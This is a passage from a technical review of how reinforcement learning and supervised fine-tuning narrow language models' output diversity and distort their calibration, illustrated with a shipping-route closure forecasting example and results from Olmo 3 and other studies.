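In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to argue that common training settings make a narrow policy the optimum, so even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would produce it. For any two answers, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy is their ratio under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of the reward difference divided by β.

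When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, a slight difference in reward can make one answer far more likely than another. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across more answers, leads to the same problem.

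When two outputs earn equal rewards, as is standard in mathematics and programming, the best policy also keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every value of β. For example, if the reference model produces a negotiated reopening eight times as often as an abandoned route and both earn the same reward, the best policy does too. At β = 0.1, the two would be equally common only if the abandoned route's reward were 0.21 higher.

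A KL penalty leaves every answer possible. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to detect them, using a KL penalty to stop either from collapsing. They prove that the penalty keeps every action's probability above zero. Dymetman proves the same for the best policy whenever the penalty's weight, β, is above zero, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability.

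These proofs don't conflict with the result of GX-Chen and colleagues, because an answer can have a probability above zero and still never appear in practice. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the formula never removes an answer completely. In the shipping example with β at 0.01, the abandoned route keeps a probability of about one in four billion, so a planner who ran the prompt a million times would almost certainly not see that ending.

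The papers also define collapse differently. Juneja and colleagues are concerned with probabilities that reach zero. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, so they might consider a policy too narrow if it gives a particular acceptable answer only 5% of the time. A planner who wants each of five scenarios once might agree. But if the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling would want the policy to give that answer 5% of the time. In theory, rewarding the answers equally is harmless for that forecaster, as long as the reference model starts with the right proportions.

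### Preferences inside the reward

The rewards in the shipping example slightly favour the expected endings, and human ratings could easily do the same. Typicality bias is raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text to less usual text of equal quality. A reward model fitted to their choices would learn this preference along with their judgements of quality.

A simple model of the bias adds α times the logarithm of an answer's reference probability to its reward, where α is the strength of the bias. The formula for the best policy then raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β and five endings are equally good, the policy squares their reference probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.58, 0.23, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01.

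This has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole answers, except that training builds the effect into the model. Even a small bias can matter. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.01, the power is 11, and the policy outputs the negotiated reopening more than 99% of the time. The derivation doesn't establish how closely real ratings follow this simple form, which is an empirical question.

Replacing human raters with a language model may only replace one preference with another. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists self-preference, the tendency to favour text like one's own, among the known biases of AI judges. If a developer used such a judge to score scenarios, those that resembled the judge's own writing would score slightly higher, and training with a weak KL penalty would magnify the difference.

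Random errors in a reward model also narrow the policy. Suppose two scenarios are equally good and no rater prefers either, but the reward model happens to score one 0.01 higher. At β = 0.001, the best policy multiplies the odds of that scenario relative to the other by about 22,000.

Rewarding correct predictions also favours one answer, even with no bias or error. Suppose a model names one ending for each of many similar closures and earns 1 when it is right. If it names the endings in their true proportions, its guess matches the real ending 27.5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.275. If it always names a negotiated reopening, the most common ending, it averages 0.40. Training therefore favours the narrow policy, although that policy is a poor source of probabilities. Developers can instead score the model's stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule.

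### Whether training reaches the best policy

The formula describes the best of all possible policies, but a real model may be unable to represent it, or training may not find it. Dymetman argues that this makes a weak penalty dangerous even when all correct answers earn the same reward. A model can easily learn to write one correct answer, because it only has to make each successive token likely. To give many correct answers their proper shares of probability, it has to get the probabilities right at every point where the answers diverge. If it can't, training with a weak penalty favours whichever policy is most often correct, which may produce very few different answers.

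Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 sequences pass. The trained policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't check the first. It can still pass by writing the same symbol three times. With β at 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 together make up 97% of its output. With β at 0.1, 000 alone makes up 97%.

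The filtered model for this problem has an entropy of about 2.0, or roughly seven effective sequences, so the loss of variety is large. Dymetman also fitted a version of the same limited policy that stays much closer to the filtered model, but it passes the verifier only 39% of the time. The limited policy therefore loses either accuracy or variety.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for large language models, which can look back at all the earlier text. Even so, Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered model. By this reasoning, a model that only has to name one of five endings should have little trouble reproducing the right proportions. Long scenarios would be harder, because the cause on the first page has to fit the ending.

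A policy can also collapse when it is able to represent the right distribution. When Dymetman gave the policy both earlier symbols as input, it could match the filtered model exactly, but training with a very weak penalty still made it collapse. The early updates increased accuracy so steeply that the policy concentrated on a few sequences before it got near the right proportions. Starting with a moderate penalty and weakening it later made the collapse much less severe.

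GRPO also doesn't optimise the objective that its users usually write down. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that its usual way of adding the KL penalty produces biased gradients. When a choice takes a single token, the penalty acts on average like one on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, that of the reference model from the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues also mention that GRPO may have estimated this divergence by accident.

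Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the divergence matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the standard divergence as mode-seeking and argue that the field has overlooked alternatives to it. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities. They also derive the best policy for the other direction, which gives each answer a probability of βq/(L − r). Here β is the strength of the penalty, q is the answer's reference probability, r is its reward, and L is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

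Applying that formula to the shipping example supports part of each position, because the direction of the penalty makes little difference to the leading answer but a very large difference to the rare ones. With β at 0.1, the five probabilities are 0.66, 0.16, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02, almost the same as under the standard penalty. With β at 0.01, the policy is narrow under either penalty, and negotiation has a probability of 95% under this one. But the abandoned route keeps a probability of about 1 in 400, compared with 3 in 10 billion under the standard penalty.

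In practice, GRPO may not provide this protection. Its KL penalty acts only on answers that are sampled, and an ending with a probability of 0.25% appears in only 2% of groups of eight. When the ending does appear, the penalty strongly raises its probability, but a short training run may contain few such groups. Some developers leave out the KL penalty, and then no formula of this kind limits how far the policy can narrow.

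### Clipping and accumulated noise

Two accounts from 2026 propose causes in the training updates themselves. One is clipping, a safeguard that GRPO takes from an earlier method, PPO. When developers make several updates from one batch of answers, clipping stops the updates from pushing a token's probability higher once it has risen by a set fraction, typically 20%. A token that starts at 60% can reach 72% before clipping applies, while one that starts at 5% can reach only 6%.

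Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, found that token entropy usually falls when an update raises the probability of an already likely token or lowers that of an unlikely one. It usually rises when an update raises the probability of an unlikely token or lowers that of a likely one. The upper limit restricts how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens, which is one of the two kinds of update that would have kept the distribution spread out.

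They tested the four cases separately by changing which tokens the clipping affected, and entropy moved in the predicted direction each time. Entropy also rose steadily when they loosened the upper limit for unlikely tokens and tightened it for likely ones. These experiments are good evidence that clipping influences token entropy, but weaker evidence about the variety of a model's forecasts. Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because Dang and colleagues' bandit collapses even without clipping.

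The other explanation is that noise in training reduces diversity. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on all of them, with no preference for any. The paper proves that the model's expected entropy, a measure of output diversity, falls at each step even though the average change in its parameters is zero. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the update, meaning that it curves downwards.

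Random noise in training updates can reduce a model's output diversity even when it favors no particular output. Suppose a model simulating a coin flip gives heads a probability of 0.5, and a noisy update moves this to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chance. The average probability is still 0.5, but either result lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. The next batch is sampled from the changed model, so nothing pulls the probability back to 0.5, and the reductions in entropy add up over many rounds.

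Huang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, penalising every sampled answer equally. Common answers then receive the most penalties, but the average change is still zero. Entropy again fell during training, although individual updates often raised it, because occasional sharp drops outweighed the increases.

This mechanism explains part of the difference between REINFORCE and GRPO. Once the model almost never chooses the bad arm in the bandit, nearly every sampled answer gets a reward of 1, and REINFORCE keeps drifting at random. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group of correct answers produces no update. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, methods that subtract an average this way lost less entropy than training without the subtraction. The proof covers only the version in which every answer counts equally, so their evidence for full reinforcement learning comes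 from experiments like these.

Part of a fall in total entropy can come from losing wrong answers, as with the diversity scores of Karouzos and colleagues. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, the entropy among correct answers and the entropy among wrong ones. They weight the last two by how often each kind of answer occurs. The entropy among wrong answers was usually several times that among correct ones. If correct answers have an entropy of 1 and wrong ones 3, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the total from 3.0 to 1.9, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

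## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training?

In the model family with the most complete public record, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the diversity before reinforcement learning began. An early study suggested that reinforcement learning caused the loss, but its baseline model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

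Kirk and colleagues released *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts paired with summaries. They then applied RLHF to the fine-tuned model, using about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries. The RLHF model's summaries beat the references more often than the supervised model's did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the fine-tuning data. In a separate test on following instructions, RLHF's advantage was clearest on multi-step instructions, the inputs least like the training data.

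The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, as measured by both n-grams and embeddings. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference, so there is no evidence that the RLHF summaries contradicted one another less often.

Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both the quality and the diversity of the summaries. The researchers expected the drop in quality, but the formula for the best policy predicts a rise in diversity, since a stronger penalty should bring the model back towards the more varied supervised one.

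The study compared RLHF only with supervised fine-tuning, so it could not show how much diversity the supervised stage had already removed. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step separately and found that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and output diversity differently.

### Three lines of training from one base model

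Karouzos and colleagues could follow the loss from the beginning because the developers of Olmo 3 released a version of the model after every training stage. The researchers tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and contested questions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6.

The versions are the base model and three lines of training that descend from it:

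- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR followed.
- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their supervised examples came from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models.
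- The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table gives the change at each stage in the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
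| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, the base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers to a prompt, and the final Think and Instruct models gave about 1.8. Losses were among the largest on contested questions, where both kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. In story writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Writing scenarios is probably more like these open-ended tasks than like mathematics, but none of the 15 tasks involved making a forecast.

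The Instruct model's 38% loss of diversity after supervised fine-tuning is a net figure. Instruct training started from the supervised fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Further fine-tuning on the more varied examples restored 24 percentage points. DPO then removed almost another 38 points.

The effect of reinforcement learning also varies widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37 points of the Instruct model's diversity, after DPO had added 21. That one task accounts for more than half of the model's average loss at this stage. The Think line gained 11 points on summarising news and almost nothing on mathematics.

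### Is reinforcement learning the main cause?

For Olmo 3, the figures for each training stage are strong evidence that reinforcement learning did not directly cause most of the loss of diversity. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning has little effect on diversity in general.

Reinforcement learning came last in both three-stage lines, when the models had little diversity left to lose. The RL-Zero models avoid this problem because they skip the earlier stages, but most of them hardly improved. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and the final Think model solved 93%. Training that barely changes what a model can do would probably leave most of its diversity intact.

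One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on programming, raised its single-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from under 2% to 67%. The average embedding distance between all its answers was slightly higher than the base model's, but the distance between its correct programs was lower, at 0.071 compared with 0.123. A comparison of the programs' structure showed almost no change. The base model solved few of these problems, so the two sets of correct programs are not closely comparable.

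Some of the loss at the supervised stage may also come from another model's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that wrote the Think examples, was trained with reinforcement learning. If its answers were already narrow, supervised fine-tuning would have passed that narrowness on to Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large drop to the use of only two teachers, but they did not measure how diverse the teachers' own answers were.

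Comparing the Think and Instruct lines can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the method, because the lines differ in their examples, their starting points and whether the model writes out its reasoning. The two lines ended with nearly the same diversity, which suggests that broader data affected the timing of the loss more than its size.

All these figures come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models at one temperature. The researchers also tested the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0, where the embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32. That difference is much smaller than the loss in training, but they did not test the trained models at other temperatures, so we don't know how those models would behave there.

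Other model families also become more repetitive after supervised fine-tuning. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models from different families on the same instruction data. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same prompt from 0 to 100. On short instructions, the score rose for all six models. On short stories, it rose for five, including Mistral-12B, which went from 11.4 to 22.5. The exception was Qwen-3-8B, which had already been through post-training and kept trying to write out its reasoning.

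Self-BLEU measures shared wording, so these results do not show whether the other model families lost as much variety in meaning as Olmo 3 did. The results are compatible with the trained Olmo model's stories having a more varied vocabulary, because the pooled n-gram score counts repetition within a single answer and Self-BLEU does not.

### Does the written reasoning cause the narrowing?

A Think model reasons through a problem before answering, so its answers might converge because its reasoning always reaches the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered immediately. They compared only the final answers produced with and without reasoning.

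On 12 of the 15 tasks, the final model's diversity stayed about as low as before or fell further. Accuracy dropped from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval. The embeddings of the GSM8K answers were as close together as before, but the NLI measure rose from 0.70 to 0.87, which the researchers interpret as a greater variety of wrong answers.

They conclude that suppressing the reasoning did not restore diversity on any task, but their results for summarising contradict this. The distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose on both news datasets. However, quality fell sharply. The share of Reddit summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference dropped from 38% to 13%.

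The test therefore supports only the conclusion that, in most tasks, the narrowing does not depend on writing out the reasoning and must come from what the model learned in training. In summarising, removing the reasoning restored variety but made the summaries much worse, and the study did not separate useful variety from errors.

A model's reasoning can also become more uniform. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR reduces varied lines of reasoning to a few shared patterns, particularly on prompts the model saw during training. The effect is regular enough that the similarity among a model's sampled answers can help identify those prompts.

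### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer?

The next table uses Karouzos and colleagues' results on six tasks with checkable answers. It compares the diversity of the base model's answers with that of the final Instruct model's, first for all answers and then for correct answers only. The last column divides the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

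| Task | All answers: base, Instruct | Correct answers: base, Instruct | Share of the fall found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349, 0.154 | 0.333, 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146, 0.057 | 0.119, 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172, 0.078 | 0.135, 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291, 0.069 | 0.196, 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198, 0.101 | 0.145, 0.087 | 60% |
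| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411, 0.093 | 0.123, 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of broken programs, while nearly all the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers. The paper's summary gives somewhat different shares, such as 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for the final models, which imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think.

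When a model's answers vary less, users also gain less from running a prompt many times. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but it raised the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points. Much of this difference is because the Think model, at 93%, had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

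### Does reinforcement learning remove solutions the base model could reach?

The dispute over pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is about whether reinforcement learning reduces the number of problems a model can solve, as well as the variety of its answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics benchmarks. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

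Lucky guesses could explain this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions each model had solved. The base model had given at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On a harder competition test, the base model could solve almost every problem the trained model could. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

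They also tested two possible remedies. Raising the temperature until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 barely changed single-attempt accuracy but made pass@128 much lower. This result and the earlier one on summaries are reasons to doubt that a KL penalty reliably preserves diversity in practice.

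Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, widened the range of problems a model could solve. The same kind of training removed most of the Think line's diversity, which measures how much a model's answers to the same problem differ. Both results can hold because a model can learn from a stronger one how to solve more problems while learning only one way to solve each. The final Think model solved 60% of the geometry problems within 16 attempts, compared with 50% for the base model, even though its answers to each problem were more alike.

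*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and argues that the losses should fall mainly on problems it solves only occasionally. Training samples few answers at a time, so the model can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears.

Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that, under certain conditions, any gain in single-attempt accuracy reduces the chance of solving some problem. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model chooses among strategies shared across problems, and each strategy is the only way to solve some of them. Raising the probability of one strategy lowers the probability of another, which reduces the chance of solving the problems that require it.

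For example, suppose strategy A always works on 70% of the problems, strategy B always works on the other 30%, and neither works on the other's problems. A model that picks each strategy half the time solves 50% of the problems on the first attempt and 99.9% within ten attempts. If training raises A's share to 90%, first-attempt success rises to 66%, but success within ten attempts falls to about 90%.

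The loss need not occur if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. More importantly, Liu's model fixes the chance that each strategy solves each problem, so training can change how often a language model uses a strategy but not how well it carries one out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR produces new abilities by improving how well the model carries out strategies. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds in about 0.08% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about 12%. The theorem therefore can't settle whether real training adds abilities.

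In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same problems for 20 rounds. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that had previously been solvable. Between rounds 5 and 20, average single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

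Some of this movement is chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% probability of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem can appear to become solvable when nothing has changed. An experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved more often lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate.

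Later work also found the decline that Yue and colleagues measured, but their conclusion that RLVR adds no new abilities now looks too strong. The measured losses seem to depend on how long the model is trained and on which problems. All these experiments used fairly small models and problems with checkable answers. They suggest that a forecasting model could lose unusual but correct lines of thought in the same way, but none of them tested this.

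### Similarity between different developers' models

A user who keeps getting the same answer from one model might try another company's model, but this helps only if the two models have narrowed towards different answers. Suppose both models name the endings of the shipping-route closure with the narrowed frequencies, 68% for negotiation and 16% for naval escorts. One answer from each will match 51% of the time, as often as two answers from the same model. If the second model instead named escorts 68% of the time and negotiation 16%, the answers would match only 24% of the time, although each model would be as repetitive as before.

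*Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues on open-ended prompts, showed high similarity among outputs across a wide range of model families and sizes, according to Karouzos and colleagues. The training of Olmo 3 suggests one way such similarity could arise. Olmo 3 learned to imitate answers from other developers' models, because its supervised training examples came from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's models. If many developers train on answers from the same few models, their own models could converge on the same stories and explanations. Their probability forecasts would not necessarily move together, because two models can tell the same story about how a closure ends and still disagree about how likely it is.

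## Can repeated answers from one model be trusted as a probability?

Counting a model's repeated answers gives a good estimate of an event's probability only if the model names outcomes as often as they occur. Post-training tends to distort those frequencies. Averaging the probabilities that the model states across runs is safer, but the average keeps any error that all the runs share.

### Counting answers

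In the shipping example, a user who counts the narrowed model's answers would forecast 0.68, 0.16, 0.13, 0.02 and 0.01 for the five endings, whose true probabilities are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

With several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them. Reporting the true probabilities gives an expected score of 0.725 rather than zero, because even a perfect forecaster can't know which ending will occur. Any other forecast worsens the expected score by the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones. For the narrowed model's frequencies, that sum is 0.28² + 0.09² + 0.07² + 0.08² + 0.04², or about 0.10, so the expected score is 0.82. This is worse than the 0.80 from treating all five endings as equally likely, with a probability of 0.20 each.

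A small number of runs adds sampling noise. If the model gives an ending with long-run frequency q, the share of n runs that give that ending has variance q(1 − q)/n. The table shows the range that contains about 95% of estimates for negotiation, and the expected penalty added to 0.725.

| Runs | Usual estimate for negotiation, narrowed model | Added penalty, narrowed model | Added penalty, model that matches the true probabilities |
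|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.10 | less than 0.001 |

More runs reduce the noise but not the gap between 0.68 and 0.40. With ten runs, the usual margin of error is wide enough to include the true probability. With 10,000, a user who relied on that margin would be almost certain of a wrong number, because it reflects only how precisely the user has measured the model's answers, not the uncertainty about the shipping routes.

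The narrowed model scores slightly better with one or two runs. A single answer treated as a certainty scores best when it is the most likely answer, and the narrowed model gives that answer more often. With three or more runs, the accurate model scores better.

### When frequencies match accuracy

For a base model, the share of repeated answers that agree can be a reliable probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains this using the logarithmic score that pretraining optimises. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time. Making that answer slightly less likely on all such questions would improve the score, so pretraining should already have made the change if it was easy to learn. The change is easy to learn only if the model can predict how its answers will be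 distributed before it writes the first token. The paper proves that a model's most common answers are calibrated if and only if no improvement of this kind remains, but it is an assumption that pretraining finds all the easy improvements.

The researchers tested the idea in more than 650 evaluations of models with up to about 70 billion parameters, on trivia and mathematics. For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

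In one model family built on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO. That fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same logarithmic score as pretraining. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the diversity. Together, the two results loosely suggest that diversity and calibration can decline at different stages, though they come from different models and tasks. This is possible because a model whose answers become more alike stays calibrated if they also become correct more often.

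Written reasoning can also distort the frequencies, sometimes in the opposite direction. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but far from unanimous, so its share of the answers understated the probability that it was correct.

These evaluations check only the most common answer to each question, so they can't show whether an ending that a model names 1% of the time should be given a 1% probability. They also use questions whose answers were already settled. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more knowledge would remove from uncertainty that would remain. Trivia questions involve mostly the first kind, but predicting how a blockade will end involves both. A base model could have learned the right probabilities for the possible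 endings only if its training text described enough similar cases.

### Post-training and confidence on quiz questions

Evidence that post-training damages calibration goes back several years. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) briefly tested a model trained with RLHF and found it badly miscalibrated, although sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tasks. The paper warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature couldn't fix. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then showed that RLHF reduced GPT-4's calibration.

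Few developers have followed that example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine later models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outside researchers have to measure calibration themselves, mostly on models whose base versions are public.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the calibration of six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It uses the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share correct in each group. A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer's letter. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 for the base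 models to 0.22 for the post-trained models in their normal chat format, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

Most of that increase remained when the researchers ran the post-trained models without the chat format, so the training itself caused most of it. However, because the models had been through different mixtures of post-training methods, the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

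Post-trained models also did worse when asked to state probabilities. The researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer and asked for its confidence as a percentage. The average error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones. Post-trained models were also about 18 points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the gap was 11 points.

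When the four options appeared as the model's own answers, its average confidence in each added up to between roughly 200% and 315%, depending on how the question was asked. A user who asks about the five endings of the closure in separate conversations could also get probabilities that sum to far more than 100%. Asking for all five in one answer at least lets the user see the inconsistency.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found a less uniform pattern when they followed one model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, through post-training. The table gives its expected calibration error on trivia questions after each stage.

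| After this stage | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Agreement among sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.300 | 0.258 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.197 |
| RLVR | 0.212 | 0.205 | 0.191 |

Token probabilities became less reliable at each stage, while stated confidence became more reliable. The researchers say the quality of stated confidence is unstable because it depends on how well a model follows instructions, so later training may only have taught the model to handle the request for a number. The last column uses a rescaled entropy instead of the share of the most common answer. The two measures could move differently even on the same model, which may explain why the column seems to conflict with the harm that DPO did to sampled frequencies in the Mistral family.

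Post-training also doesn't seem to erase the information needed for calibrated answers. When Tan, Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3.1 score the answers of its post-trained version, the error on trivia questions fell from 0.173 to 0.031. This method requires access to both versions, which rules out most commercial models.

### Do forecasts of real events show the same damage?

All the comparisons above between base and post-trained models use questions that already had answers. Studies of future events usually test only post-trained models, so they can show that forecasts are miscalibrated but not that general post-training caused the miscalibration.

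*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast, on 296 open-ended questions about events in the news. The model answered each question ten times at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the average share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37% and the model's stated confidence stayed at about 50%.

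A user who counted answers could therefore have reported 66% or 30%, depending on the temperature, which made almost no difference to accuracy. At some temperature in between, average agreement must equal average accuracy. Even then, the counts would be calibrated only if the model were also right more often on questions where its answers agreed more.

The stated probabilities were steadier but too high. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Stated probabilities below 50% were close to correct. As with the trivia questions, the model's internal activations contained better information. A small classifier that read them had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

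The reasoning in repeated runs may also change the answers less than it appears to. Sarfati and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same either way. The token probabilities also revealed plausible answers that never appeared in 50 runs.

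In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report the opposite bias in yes-or-no forecasts. Language models hedge towards 0.5, for instance stating 0.6 for an event with a probability of 0.85. The team corrects this by multiplying the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by √3, which turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. On 498 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

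Their suggestion that RLHF causes the hedging is plausible but untested. The corrected forecasts were also averages of ten runs, and averaging can produce excessive caution. When several forecasters are each calibrated but hold different pieces of evidence, their average is usually too close to the middle because none of them had all the evidence. If part of the caution came from averaging, the improvement from the correction overstates how cautious a single run is.

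The two biases may also come from the types of question asked. Eternis-Forecaster chose one answer from many possibilities and then rated its own choice, the kind of task in which the quiz studies found overconfidence, whereas the yes-or-no questions named the event in advance. Stated probabilities avoid the arithmetic problem of counting answers, but without checking past forecasts of the same kind, a user can't assume that they are calibrated or know which way to correct them.

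### What averaging can remove

A user can ask the model for a probability, such as 0.55, in each of several runs and take the mean, rather than counting answers. This reduces the part of the error that varies from run to run.

Suppose each run misses the true probability by an amount with variance σ², and the misses of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The mean of n runs then misses by an amount with variance

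σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

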